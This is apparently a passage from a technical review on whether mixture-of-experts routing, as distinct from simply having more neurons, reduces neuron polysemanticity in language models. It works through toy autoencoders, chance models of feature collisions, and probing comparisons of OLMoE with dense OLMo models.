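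Doubling that width would therefore halve the squared overlaps and reduce a typical overlap by about 30%, but all of the sharing would remain. The vocabulary doesn't grow with the width in this analysis, so the result doesn't depend on new features. The result doesn't apply directly to the capacity effect, because the wide dense control has more neurons but the same residual width. If feed-forward neurons behave similarly, interference should fade gradually as neurons are added. The same study also found, in toy networks, that changing weight decay (a setting that shrinks weights during training) could move a network of fixed width from weak to strong superposition. Training settings can matter as much as size, as with the learning rate in the experiments of Jermyn and colleagues.

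### Wider models with a fixed number of weights

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) found a clear benefit from width in language models trained on Python code, under the unusual constraint that most weights must be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. This constraint let the researchers widen a model without adding nonzero weights.

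They judged interpretability with 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the quotation mark that closes a string. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping its loss on the task at a set level, then counted the remaining connections. A smaller count means that the task uses fewer parts of the network. When they widened the models but kept the number of layers and nonzero weights fixed, this count fell and the models predicted code better.

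This gives some support to the idea that more neurons help, but the extra neurons were not the only change. Because the total number of connections was fixed, each neuron in the wider model has fewer of them and can combine less information. In the wide dense control, the new neurons would have as many weights as the old ones. Gao and colleagues also widened the whole model, including the residual stream, and they measured circuit size, which isn't the same as polysemanticity.

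Even in these models, some neurons in the circuits for harder tasks were polysemantic. Gao and colleagues suggest that this polysemanticity might disappear if the layers had millions of neurons instead of thousands, but they also suggest that a little superposition may always be useful to a model. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. That comparison shows the benefit of sparse weights but does not isolate the effect of width.

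### The sign and size to expect

Extra neurons alone probably reduce polysemanticity when it is measured on a fixed list of concepts, as in probing studies. The toy experiments and the Pythia trend both suggest this, and the allocation rule gives a reason. Features of middling importance should improve most, because the most important features already have a full dimension in the narrow model, while the rarest may still share dimensions in the wide one. When polysemanticity is measured on randomly drawn neurons, the effect could be close to zero, because new features may take up the extra room. Polysemanticity could even increase if the number of features grows faster than the number of neurons.

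The size of the effect is much harder to predict. OLMoE has 65,536 neurons per layer, against 8,192 in its active-matched dense model. Suppose, for illustration, that the dense layer represents 4,000 features, which share neurons only by chance. About 39% of the features would share a neuron with another feature. In a dense layer with 65,536 neurons, that figure would fall to 6% if the layer still represented 4,000 features, and to 17% if it represented 12,000. If the number of features also grew eightfold, the figure would stay at 39%. Nobody knows how many features either layer represents, so there is no standard capacity effect to subtract from a published comparison between an MoE and a dense model.

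## How routing could change polysemanticity on its own

Even with the total number of neurons fixed at Eh, a router could reduce polysemanticity by making it less worthwhile for features to share neurons, by keeping features in different experts from interfering, or by limiting the tokens each neuron receives. None of these effects is certain, and routing also creates some pressure toward more polysemanticity.

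### The cost of an idle neuron

Elhage and colleagues expected less superposition in MoE models because these models compute only some of their neurons on each token. A dense layer computes a neuron dedicated to Harry Potter on every token, including those in scientific papers. If computation is limited, this is wasteful, and superposition avoids the waste by letting several rare features share a neuron.

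In an idealized layer, only the neurons that fire use computation. If features A and B each appear on one token in 1,000, and almost never together, a neuron they share fires on about two tokens in 1,000, while two dedicated neurons fire on one in 1,000 each. Both arrangements use about the same computation, but the dedicated neurons can't confuse A with B. Sharing saves computation only when both features are present, which is also when interference does harm. Elhage and colleagues think this layer is too optimistic a model of an MoE, because a router switches whole blocks of neurons. In preliminary tests, they found that superposition was not optimal when judged by how much each activation reduced the loss.

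However, splitting a shared neuron requires a second one, and none is available if the total stays at Eh. Training doesn't reward saved computation either, because the loss measures only prediction errors and load balance, and the router runs k experts whatever they contain. The argument therefore explains why an MoE can have more neurons than an active-matched dense model, but it doesn't predict that routing changes polysemanticity on its own.

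Routing can still change the incentives at a fixed total, because it can make a feature more common within an expert. Suppose a layer runs one of eight equally busy experts on each token, and a feature appears on one token in 1,000. If the router sends all the tokens with that feature to the same expert, the feature appears on one in 125 of that expert's tokens. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues had less superposition when features were more common. By the allocation rule from the previous section, with the same 1/i importances and enough features in the data, about 60 features would share dimensions for each one with a full dimension, instead of about 500. More features would have a full dimension in that expert, and more of the rare ones would not be represented at all. If the router instead spreads the feature's tokens evenly over the experts, the feature's frequency stays at one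 in 1,000 in each expert and this effect disappears.

### Fewer competitors, fewer neurons

In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) make a different argument, based on interference. Any feature in a dense layer can interfere with any other, but features routed to different experts in an MoE use different neurons, so each feature competes only with others in its own expert. Chaudhari and colleagues expect this to reduce the pressure towards superposition.

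However, each feature also has fewer neurons to choose from. The chance model from the previous section shows that the two changes cancel. Suppose that each of n features settles on one of E experts at random and then on one of that expert's h neurons. Two given features land in the same expert with probability 1/E, and then on the same neuron with probability 1/h. The expected number of colliding pairs is

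n(n − 1)/2 × 1/E × 1/h = n(n − 1) / 2Eh

which is the number for an undivided layer of Eh neurons. With 1,000 features and four experts of 1,024 neurons, only a quarter of the pairs can collide, but each of those is four times as likely to, and the expected number is 122 with or without the experts. A partition can therefore reduce polysemanticity only if the router groups the features in a useful way or if training uses the neurons differently.

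Grouping changes which features collide. Suppose that the 1,000 features come from four domains of 250 features each, one of them LaTeX. The expected collisions are:

| Layer with 4,096 neurons | Pairs from the same domain | Pairs from different domains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undivided | 30 | 92 | 122 |
| Four experts, features assigned at random | 30 | 92 | 122 |
| Four experts, one for each domain | 122 | 0 | 122 |

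A router that gives each domain its own expert removes every collision between domains but causes just as many new ones within them. Whether this makes the neurons less polysemantic depends on whether a neuron that responds to both LaTeX superscripts and subscripts counts as polysemantic. Training may then reduce the total number of collisions, because features from the same domain occur together more often. Their interference therefore does more harm, and separating them onto different neurons lowers the loss more.

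A router may well do the opposite and assign the same expert to features that rarely occur together. *RouterInterp* argues that this is a good way to reduce interference. Unrelated features would then keep sharing neurons, because the overlap does so little harm. The grouping that is best for prediction could therefore be bad for making neurons monosemantic.

To see which grouping real routers use, the *RouterInterp* study trained sparse autoencoders on OLMoE and used existing ones for GPT-OSS-20B. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that represents a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. For each expert, the researchers took the 20 features that best predicted its selection and sorted them into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert for a single domain would have all 20 in one cluster, and random assignment would spread them over about 16.6.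 Experts averaged 10.8 clusters in a late layer of OLMoE and 11.3 in a late layer of GPT-OSS-20B. One expert responds both to C preprocessor directives and to herbs and spices. These routers group features better than chance but are far from giving each domain its own expert.

Even perfect grouping would limit interference only among neurons. *Mixture of Wide Experts* (2026) points out that the selected experts in a standard MoE all add their outputs to the same coordinates of the residual stream, so features from different experts can still interfere there. The paper proposes an MoE in which every expert reads the whole input but writes only to its own block of coordinates.

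### What a neuron receives

Suppose a neuron's weights make it respond to LaTeX superscripts and German articles such as "der" and "die". In a dense layer, it fires on both. If the same neuron is in an expert that receives only LaTeX tokens, it fires only on superscripts, although its weights haven't changed.

One can regard this as a real reduction in polysemanticity. In the earlier notation, an MoE layer passes on the masked activations m(x) ⊙ u(x). The mask is zero for this neuron on every German token, so no later part of the model receives its response to "der". One can therefore describe what the neuron contributes on ordinary text by calling it a superscript neuron. Herbst and colleagues lean toward this view. They describe the router as a coarse filter and argue that restricted inputs and cleaner neurons together make an entire expert interpretable.

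The opposing view is that the selectivity comes from the router and the neuron is as polysemantic as before. Similarly, a researcher could make a dense layer look cleaner by examining it only on LaTeX text. Elhage and colleagues found that toy networks often give orthogonal directions to features that occur together, so a network can appear free of superposition on a narrow set of inputs. They consider this insufficient for safety claims, which have to hold on all inputs. An odd prompt might lead the router to send a German token to the LaTeX expert, and the neuron would then respond to it.

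The disagreement is about which activations to measure. If the masked activations m(x) ⊙ u(x) are the right quantity, the filter is part of the routing effect, since it changes what the model computes and not only what the researcher looks at. If the raw activations u(x) are the right quantity, the filter contributes nothing directly. It may still contribute through training, because a neuron that never receives German tokens gets no training signal from them and has no reason to learn a German feature. Any response it has to "der" would be an accident of its other weights. A comparison can report both measurements, provided that it doesn't mix them. (Herbst and colleagues probed raw activations on routed tokens only, which affects the scores in a further way.)

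The filter's effect also depends on how reliable it is. Suppose superscripts make up one token in 1,000 and German articles one in 100. In the dense layer, about 91% of the neuron's firings are on German articles. If the router sends the expert every superscript and 1% of the German articles, that share falls to 9%. If it lets half of the articles through, the share is still 83%.

Studies disagree about whether real routers filter this cleanly. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts specialise in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, and report F1 scores above 0.8 for most of their descriptions of experts. *RouterInterp* applied their method to a harder test, with 15 positive and 85 negative examples per expert, and the average F1 score fell to 0.38 on GPT-OSS-20B and 0.31 on OLMoE. Part of the drop comes from the smaller share of positive examples, since always answering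 "active" scores 0.67 on the balanced test that Herbst and colleagues used but only 0.26 on the harder one. Herbst and colleagues also drew their test examples from the text on which an expert had its strongest effect. An expert can look specialised on that text while its neurons still receive many unrelated tokens on which the expert's effect is weaker.

A router computes one linear score per expert, so in a layer with E experts, at most E directions in the residual stream can affect its choice. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026) separated the residual stream vector in six MoE models into the part that affects the router and the part that can't. Information about language, token identity and position was mostly in the second part, and in the middle layers the first part contained almost none of it. A router in those layers is therefore unlikely to separate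 German articles from French ones, though it might well separate articles from superscripts.

Ye and colleagues also found that single experts are polysemantic but that sequences of experts across layers are not. In GPT-OSS-20B, tokens that pass through the same experts from layer 8 to layer 16 tend to have similar meanings, such as "overseas" and its Chinese equivalents. But this doesn't narrow the range of tokens a neuron receives, because each neuron belongs to one expert in one layer and processes the tokens from every path through that expert.

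### One expert for every combination

Chaudhari and colleagues also give a theoretical construction of an MoE with no polysemanticity. The toy model must reproduce its input, a list of *n* features, at most *a* of which are active at once. Each expert has *m* hidden units, where *a* ≤ *m*. The construction includes an expert for every possible set of *a* features, and each expert gives every feature in its set its own hidden unit. For each input, the router selects one expert that matches the active features. If the features are non-negative, a linear router can do this by scoring each expert with the sum of its features' values.

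If there are six features, at most two are active at once, and each expert has two units, the layer needs 15 experts, one for each pair of features. All 30 hidden units are monosemantic, but a dense layer could achieve the same with six units, one per feature. The expert layer uses five times as many because each feature appears in five experts, once with each possible partner.

The number of experts explodes in larger cases. With 100 features and at most five active, there are about 75 million combinations, so the layer needs over 376 million hidden units to represent 100 features. (Chaudhari and colleagues give the number of experts as the number of ways to choose m features from n. But each expert corresponds to a set of a features, so the correct count is the number of ways to choose a from n. The two agree in the small case, where a and m are both 2.)

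The construction proves that an MoE with enough experts can be monosemantic, but it doesn't show that routing helps at a fixed total number of units. It suggests a disadvantage when only one expert runs. Suppose that any two features can occur together and that each expert has fewer units than there are features. No single expert can then represent a given feature alongside all its possible partners, so the feature needs a unit in at least two experts. To represent all n features perfectly with monosemantic units, the MoE therefore needs at least 2n units, while the dense layer needs n. Routing saves computation on the units themselves, since only two of the 30 run on each input in the small case, but the monosemanticity comes from the added size.

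### Narrow experts, load balancing and duplicates

In an undivided layer, a feature can use any free neuron, but in an MoE, it has to use one in an expert that receives its tokens. Suppose 4,000 features have to share 4,096 neurons. The undivided layer has room for all of them. Now divide it into four experts of 1,024 neurons, and suppose one expert receives 1,600 features and each of the others 800. The first expert has 576 more features than neurons, so some of its neurons must be polysemantic if it represents them all, while the other three have a total of 672 spare neurons. The usual balancing loss doesn't prevent this, because it equalises the number of tokens per expert, not features.

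Load balancing can also stop a router from grouping features by domain. Training frameworks often compute the balancing loss separately on each micro-batch, the few sequences that one processor handles at a time. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, observe that this pushes the router to spread even a single sequence of code equally over all the experts. They computed the loss over the whole training batch instead, so the router could send most of a code sequence to a few experts as long as other sequences used the rest.

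With micro-batch balancing, no expert received more than 15% of the tokens in the code, mathematics or literature samples that Qiu and colleagues examined. With whole-batch balancing, many experts received more than 20% of the mathematics tokens. In a model with 3.4 billion total parameters, perplexity also improved, from 8.17 to 8.04, when the balancing loss covered 512 sequences at a time instead of four. Computing the loss on the same number of tokens as a micro-batch, but drawn at random from the whole batch, worked almost as well, so the benefit came from the variety of the text, not its quantity. Qiu and colleagues didn't measure polysemanticity. But if the router spreads LaTeX tokens over every expert, it can neither shield neurons from unrelated text nor make LaTeX features more common in any one expert. Routing could therefore have different effects in two MoE models with the same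 numbers of neurons and experts, just because they were balanced differently.

Spreading a feature's tokens over several experts also means that each of those experts needs its own copy of the feature. Suppose that every feature occupies one neuron in each of c randomly chosen experts. Two features then have c²/E experts in common on average, and in each of these they collide with probability 1/h. The expected number of collisions becomes

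c² × n(n − 1) / 2Eh

With 1,000 features and 4,096 neurons, this chance model predicts 488 collisions if every feature has two copies, compared with 122 if each has one. If only 10% of the features have a second copy, collisions rise by 21%, to about 148. Under this model, duplication makes an MoE more polysemantic than an undivided layer of the same size.

The nearest experimental evidence comes from sparse autoencoders. In *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024) divided an autoencoder's dictionary among experts and used a router to select one expert for each input. They compared it with an undivided dictionary of the same total size, 24,576 features, on activations from GPT-2 small. Between 5% and 10% of features had a near-duplicate with routing, compared with almost none in the undivided dictionary. They explain that, however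 the features are divided, some in different experts will occur together, so some experts have to learn the same features.

The routed version also reconstructed the activations less accurately. With eight experts, it explained 73.3% of the variance in the feed-forward outputs of layer 8, compared with 78.2% for the undivided version, though the difference in the residual stream was tiny. Its features were not clearly easier to interpret either. Given descriptions of them, a language model recognised more of the text on which the features were active than it did for the undivided version, but also gave more false alarms. The two versions have the same total size, as a test of the routing effect requires, but comparing them doesn't measure that effect, because training pushes both towards clean features and nothing comparable pushes the neurons of a language model. The need for duplicates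 probably does carry over to language models.

Running more than one expert should reduce that need. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) attributes the duplicates to poor specialisation and proposes an autoencoder that selects at least two experts for each input and keeps the strongest features from all of them. The six-feature example shows why this could help. Three experts with two units each, running one at a time, can't represent every pair of features. Six experts with one unit each, running two at a time, can do so if we ignore the gate weights, because any two features can be active together without a second copy of either. Both layers have six units and an active fraction of one third, so the routing effect may depend on the number of experts that run together as well as on the active fraction. OLMoE and GPT-OSS-20B have the same active fraction, but a token can combine features from eight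 experts in OLMoE and only four in GPT-OSS-20B.

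## Toy autoencoders compared at equal total size

Chaudhari and colleagues trained small MoEs and dense models with the same total number of hidden dimensions, the comparison needed to test the effect of routing. They found less superposition in the MoEs, but the MoEs also did worse at the task. The study's score is also hard to interpret when more than one expert runs.

### Autoencoders with and without a router

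The task comes from Elhage and colleagues. Each input is a list of n features, and each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A dense autoencoder compresses the list to m numbers and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU sets negative values to zero. The column Wᵢ is the direction that represents feature i. The weights are tied, so the same matrix W compresses and rebuilds the list. The loss is the squared error on each feature, weighted by the feature's importance.

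In the MoE version, each expert is a smaller autoencoder with its own tied weights. A linear router reads the features directly, selects k experts and weights their outputs.

One comparison at equal total size used 20 features, a dense model with six dimensions, and an MoE with three experts of two dimensions each. The dense model represented 10 features, or 1.67 per dimension. The MoE represented eight, or 1.33 per dimension if no feature appears in two experts.

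A larger comparison used 100 equally important features and 20 dimensions. The dense model kept the dimensions together, while three MoEs split them into four experts of five dimensions (one active), ten of two (two active), or 20 of one (five active). The MoEs again had fewer features per dimension than the dense model.

Equal totals matter because extra dimensions can lower the score without any router. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports that dense versions of the same autoencoder represented 16 or 17 features with five dimensions and 41 to 46 with 20. The average number of features sharing a dimension fell from 3.2–4.1 to 2.2–2.5. Adding dimensions doesn't always lower this average. Elhage and colleagues found that, when all features were equally important and far outnumbered the dimensions, doubling the dimensions doubled the number of features learned.

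### The separate comparison at equal active size

Chaudhari and colleagues also drew phase diagrams, which show how a model represents a feature as the feature's importance and frequency vary. Elhage and colleagues had found that dense models switch abruptly between not representing a feature, representing it in a shared dimension and representing it in its own dimension. The MoEs showed no such switches. Chaudhari and colleagues concluded that the ratio of active to total experts describes an MoE better than feature sparsity or importance.

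But these diagrams match the MoE to the dense model on active dimensions, so they mix the routing effect with the capacity effect. An MoE with two one-dimensional experts can keep apart two features that a one-dimensional dense model can't, but so can a two-dimensional dense model.

The transitions may also look smooth because they are averaged over experts. A feature can be common among one expert's inputs and rare among another's, so the experts may switch at different points, and their average would look smooth even if each expert changed abruptly.

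Herbst and colleagues cite the toy experiments as a sign that sparser routing can reduce superposition. The comparison with 100 features doesn't test that trend either, because the active fractions of its three MoEs are 25%, 20% and 25%. It provides evidence on how MoEs compare with a dense model of equal total size, but little on how sparse the routing should be.

### Less sharing or fewer features

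The dense models had lower loss, by about 0.03 to 0.08. With 100 features, the dense model had lower loss at every level of feature sparsity. Chaudhari and colleagues describe the losses as comparable, but even a modest gap matters because a model can reduce superposition simply by representing less.

Suppose, for example, that a model has one dimension for two equally important features, each present on 10% of inputs. A model that represents one feature and always guesses the average for the other has no superposition and an expected loss of about 0.031. A model that represents the two features in opposite directions makes errors only when both are present, and its expected loss is about 0.003. The second model has roughly a ninth of the loss, but it scores as more polysemantic because it represents twice as many features per dimension.

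In the comparison with 20 features, the dense model represented more features and had more of them per dimension. So the MoE may have avoided some sharing by leaving features out. A comparison at equal loss would help test this.

Routing also causes an error that the number of features per dimension doesn't capture. When four features share two dimensions, with an opposite pair in each, a dense model can rebuild one feature from each pair at the same time. If the two dimensions belong to different experts and only one expert runs, the output lacks one of the two features. Both models have two features per dimension, but if each feature is again present on 10% of inputs, the expected loss rises from about 0.007 for the dense model to about 0.013 for the routed one, even when the router always selects the expert whose features have the larger total.

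Running several experts together should reduce this error, and the results are consistent with that. The MoEs' loss came closer to the dense model's as the number of experts increased. The MoEs with four and 20 experts both run five of their 20 dimensions, so the number of experts that run together may matter even when total size and active fraction are the same, as in the earlier six-feature example.

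Very small experts could lower the score for another reason. A one-dimensional expert has only two directions, so a third feature would have to point the same way as one of the others, and the expert would gain nothing from it. A dense model can fit more than two features per dimension, with the pentagon described earlier or with the square antiprisms that Elhage and colleagues also observed, which fit eight features into three dimensions. The two-feature limit doesn't matter for a language model with a thousand neurons per expert, and it doesn't apply to the toy MoE with five dimensions per expert.

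### How the score counts experts

For a dense model, the number of features per dimension is ‖W‖²/m, where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squares of all the entries of W. This works because the squared length of Wᵢ is close to 1 for a feature that the model represents and close to 0 for one that it ignores, so adding up the squared lengths roughly counts the represented features. For an MoE, Chaudhari and colleagues use

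(1/k) Σₑ pₑ ‖Wᵉ‖²/m

where Wᵉ is the matrix of expert e and m is the number of dimensions in each expert. They describe pₑ in two ways, as the probability that the router uses expert e and as the average gate weight of expert e. If k experts run on every input, the probabilities of use add up to k. The average gate weights add up to 1.

If the experts are weighted by their probabilities of use, the weights sum to k, so the factor 1/k makes the score an average over experts. If they are weighted by gate weights, nothing cancels the 1/k, so the score falls as k rises even if the experts stay the same. The table shows the results if every dimension in every model holds exactly two features, each with a squared length of 1.

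| Model | Dimensions run per input | Experts run (k) | Score with probabilities of use | Score with gate weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 20 dimensions | 20 | – | 2 | 2 |
| 4 experts of 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 experts of 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 20 experts of 1 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0.4 |

With gate weights, the last MoE would seem to have less than one feature per dimension, although two features share each of them.

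The gate weights can also push the score in the other direction. When five experts run, each has a gate weight of about 0.2. If only one of them represents a feature, the output contains that feature at a fifth of its strength unless the expert compensates. With tied weights, the expert can compensate by raising the squared length of Wᵢ from 1 to 5. If all the features in the last row of the table were scaled up like this, the score would be 10 with probabilities of use and 2 with gate weights, and the gate-weight score would be the accurate one.

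The underlying problem is that the sum of squares counts features only if their squared lengths are near 1. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, point out that multiplying the weights by any constant changes this measure, and that its originators did not intend it for measuring superposition in general. Their own alternative works from activations. They train a sparse autoencoder on a layer, take each feature's share pᵢ of the total activation, and compute

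F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ)

which is the effective number of features. Five equally active features give F = 5, and in two dimensions that is 2.5 features per dimension. Scaling all the activations leaves the shares unchanged, and so leaves F unchanged. In toy models, where the true features are known, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the correct answer.

For autoencoders this small, an easier remedy is to compute the capacity formula of Scherlis and colleagues, which Elhage and colleagues call feature dimensionality, for each expert. Its value doesn't change when all the weights in an expert are multiplied by a constant, so using it would avoid the scaling problem, and it would also remove the need to choose pₑ.

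It is unclear from the published description which version of pₑ produced the reported scores. When k is 1, the two versions agree and the gate weight of the selected expert is 1, so the scaling problem disappears too. The MoE with four experts of five dimensions therefore has the most reliable score in the comparison. The scores of the other two could be too low or too high.

### When there are enough dimensions

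Another toy experiment supports a different conclusion. Chaudhari and colleagues trained 100 MoEs from ordinary random weights. Each model had 100 features and ten experts with ten dimensions each, and ran one expert per input. They then counted the features that each expert represented monosemantically, meaning without sharing a dimension. Of the 1,000 experts, 461 had no such feature, 387 had one, and 152 had more. In total, the experts had 706 such features, or about seven per model.

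Chaudhari and colleagues trained another 100 models in which the router's initial weights assigned each expert a set of features. This raised the count to 1,014, or about ten per model. They take the results as evidence that experts organise themselves around coherent groups of features when the initial weights encourage it. They propose defining specialisation by the features an expert represents monosemantically, not by how evenly the router distributes the load.

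But the ten experts have 100 dimensions in total, one for each feature. A dense autoencoder with 100 dimensions could give every feature its own dimension and reproduce the input exactly. Chaudhari and colleagues don't report such a model, but this solution follows from the task. The routed models have far more superposition than that dense model would, so routing probably reduces monosemanticity at this size.

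The figures on expert usage suggest why. With ordinary random initial weights, an expert that had one monosemantic feature received 67% of the inputs in which that feature appeared alone, but only 18% of the inputs containing it when other features could be present too. For the other 82%, the output would lack the feature unless a different expert represented it. Assigning features to experts at the start raised these figures to 100% and 24%, so when other features could be present, most inputs containing the feature still went to other experts. Representing many features besides its own therefore helps each expert reduce errors, and because an expert has only ten dimensions, those features have to share them.

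The effect of routing in these autoencoders may therefore reverse as they get larger. With 20 dimensions for 100 features, a dense model benefits greatly from superposition, and the MoEs scored lower. With 100 dimensions, a dense model doesn't need superposition, but an MoE that runs only one expert still does. Which case is closer to a real MoE depends on how many features its layers have, which is unknown.

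Duplicates are also more necessary in the autoencoder than they would be in a transformer. The autoencoder's output comes only from the selected experts, so a feature that none of them represents is lost. In a transformer, a feature already in the residual stream stays available even if no selected expert responds to it.

### What carries over to neurons

Chaudhari and colleagues say it is still unclear whether their findings generalise to large transformers, where nobody knows the distribution of features, and that their methods don't scale naturally to larger models. They also did not study how specialisation develops at scale. Their geometric account of routing, in which each expert receives the inputs within a cone of directions, may not hold when k is above 1.

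In the original task, features occur independently of one another, so the synthetic data have no domains for a router to separate or combine, which may matter a great deal in text. *RouterInterp* argues that load balancing over small batches, which can spread one domain over many experts, can also push a router to send dissimilar inputs to the same expert. Independent features can't reproduce this. For their dense models, Elhage and colleagues built groups of features that occur together, and similar data would make the MoE experiments a better guide to language models.

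Most important for this question, the scores measure superposition, not whether features line up with neurons. The hidden layer h = Wx is linear, so rotating its coordinates leaves the output unchanged, as in the residual stream. The same is true within each expert, so an expert could have no superposition and still have polysemantic coordinates. The 20 one-dimensional experts are an exception because a single coordinate can't be rotated, so if one of these experts holds two features, its coordinate responds to both.

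Lower superposition in these models would therefore not guarantee that neurons in a language model are less polysemantic. Shi and colleagues note that no one has measured how much superposition contributes to polysemanticity in a trained model, compared with the other causes. Elhage and colleagues also trained dense networks that pass the hidden values through a ReLU, which rules out such rotations. When the task was only to copy the input, the networks tended to learn solutions that bypassed the ReLU, so they switched to computing absolute values, a task that requires the ReLU. Comparing a wide dense layer with the same neurons divided among experts on that task would directly test how routing affects neurons.

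## Released language models compared by probing

The main evidence on neurons in full-sized language models comes from Herbst and colleagues, who probed models released by various developers. Neurons in the MoE models did better in almost every comparison. But each dense model has fewer neurons per layer than the MoE it was compared with, so the extra neurons could explain the results as well as the router could.

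### Twelve models and 58 concepts

Six of the models are dense and six are MoEs. The concepts are simple properties of single tokens: 16 parts of speech, 12 LaTeX concepts such as superscripts and denominators, 20 concepts from computer code such as loops and comments, and 10 properties of plain text such as consisting only of digits. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues collected 5,000 tokens, half of them positive examples. They trained the probes on three quarters of the tokens and tested them on the rest. (For an expert, they used only the tokens that the router sent to it.)

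They trained probes using 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 neurons on every layer of the dense models and every expert of the MoEs, then kept the best result for each concept and number of neurons. The one-neuron score therefore measures only the cleanest neuron found for each concept, so a model can score well even if most of its neurons are polysemantic.

Each of the four main pairs matches an MoE with a dense model that has roughly the same number of active parameters. Herbst and colleagues paired OLMoE-1B-7B with OLMo-1B, Qwen3-30B-A3B with Qwen3-4B, GLM-4.7-Flash with Llama-3.2-3B, and Mixtral-8x7B with Pythia-12B. Only the first two pairs compare models from the same family. The last pair also compares two kinds of neuron, because Pythia's feed-forward layers, unlike Mixtral's, have no gate.

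The MoEs had higher F1 scores than the dense models, and their lead was largest when the probe used a single neuron. The lead shrank as the probe used more neurons, as expected if dense layers spread a concept over several neurons and experts don't. Part of the narrowing may be a ceiling effect, since scores close to 1 leave little room for a lead. In all four categories, the MoEs scored higher on nearly every concept, and their scores varied less from concept to concept. But the averages for both kinds of model were roughly between 0.8 and 1, so the best single neuron in a dense model was often good too.

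### The OLMo control

Comparing these pairs measures the capacity effect and the routing effect together. Herbst and colleagues recognized part of this problem, that the MoEs might benefit simply from having more total parameters, so they also compared OLMoE-1B-7B with OLMo-7B, a dense model with the same total. Muennighoff and colleagues had chosen OLMoE's size to match OLMo-7B in total parameters and OLMo-1B in active parameters.

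OLMoE scored significantly higher than OLMo-7B, even though the dense model stores as many parameters and uses about five times as many on each token. Herbst and colleagues call this strong evidence that "sparse routing, rather than raw capacity, is the primary driver" of the reduced polysemanticity.

The argument works if capacity means parameters, but not if it means neurons. The table gives the sizes of the three models and of a dense model that would complete the comparison. The widths and training tokens of the two dense models come from *OLMo* (Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues, 2024) and are for the first release.

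| Model | Parameters, total / active | Layers | Residual width | Neurons per layer | Neurons in all layers | Neurons run per token | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 1.3 / 1.3 billion | 16 | 2,048 | 8,192 | 131,072 | 131,072 | 2 trillion |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 6.9 / 1.3 billion | 16 | 2,048 | 65,536 | 1,048,576 | 131,072 | 5.1 trillion |
| OLMo-7B | 6.9 / 6.9 billion | 32 | 4,096 | 11,008 | 352,256 | 352,256 | 2.5 trillion |
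| Missing dense model | 6.9 / 6.9 billion | 16 | 2,048 | 65,536 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | – |

(The width of OLMo-7B appears in print as 4,086, presumably a misprint, since the model's 32 attention heads can't divide that number evenly. The width of OLMoE follows from its size. At 2,048, its neurons take 3 × 2,048 × 1,048,576 ≈ 6.4 billion parameters, which leaves a plausible half a billion for attention and embeddings.)

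OLMoE has about three times as many neurons as OLMo-7B, for two reasons. Its residual stream is half as wide, so each neuron needs half as many parameters. It also has 6.4 billion parameters in feed-forward neurons, about one and a half times the 4.3 billion in OLMo-7B, which has more parameters in attention and embeddings.

The contrast is greater within a layer, where OLMo-7B has only a third more neurons than OLMo-1B, while OLMoE has eight times as many as OLMo-1B. OLMo-7B is larger mostly because it has more layers and a wider residual stream, so comparing it with OLMo-1B tests very little of the capacity effect. With 4,000 features per layer, as in the earlier illustration, about 30% would share a neuron by chance in OLMo-7B, compared with 39% in OLMo-1B and 6% in a dense layer with 65,536 neurons. On these assumptions, most of the possible benefit of extra neurons would require layers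 with more neurons than OLMo-7B's.

The table lacks a wide dense control for OLMoE. This model would match OLMoE in total parameters and neurons but need about five times as much compute per token. If its best single neurons scored as well as OLMoE's, routing would have no effect on this measure. If they scored no better than OLMo-1B's, routing would account for all of the difference between OLMoE and OLMo-1B, provided the training was the same.

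### What the control rules out

Even without that model, the comparison with OLMo-7B shows that neither a large number of parameters nor a large amount of computation per token is enough to give a model clean neurons. OLMoE had cleaner neurons even though the dense OLMo-7B has a wider residual stream, which should have helped it, since Liu and colleagues found less overlap between features in wider streams.

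The control also makes it less likely that OLMoE has cleaner neurons because it represents less, as may have happened in the toy autoencoders. Muennighoff and colleagues compared OLMoE with a later version of OLMo-7B, from July 2024. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, OLMoE scored 54.1% and OLMo-7B 54.9%. On HellaSwag, which tests commonsense completion of short texts, they scored 80.0% and 80.5%. The dense model did better on some other tests, but the scores are close enough that OLMoE is very unlikely to have left out a large share of what the dense model represents. OLMo-1B scored only 32.1% on MMLU, so the MoE is the better model in the active-matched pair, and a better model may need dedicated neurons for more of the concepts.

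In their introduction, Herbst and colleagues conclude more cautiously that architectural sparsity explains the difference better than total parameter count alone. The evidence supports this claim if "architectural sparsity" covers the whole MoE design, including its many narrow neurons. It doesn't show that the router specifically is responsible for the difference.

### Data and training

The OLMo models also differ from OLMoE in how they were trained. OLMoE was trained on about twice as many tokens as OLMo-7B, though Muennighoff and colleagues calculate that its training took less than half as much compute. They also changed the data, the normalisation of layer inputs and the distribution of initial weights, and they credit these changes, along with the MoE design, for OLMoE's strong performance relative to OLMo-7B. In toy networks of a fixed size, the learning rate and the initial biases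 were enough to change polysemanticity, so such training details could affect the probing results.

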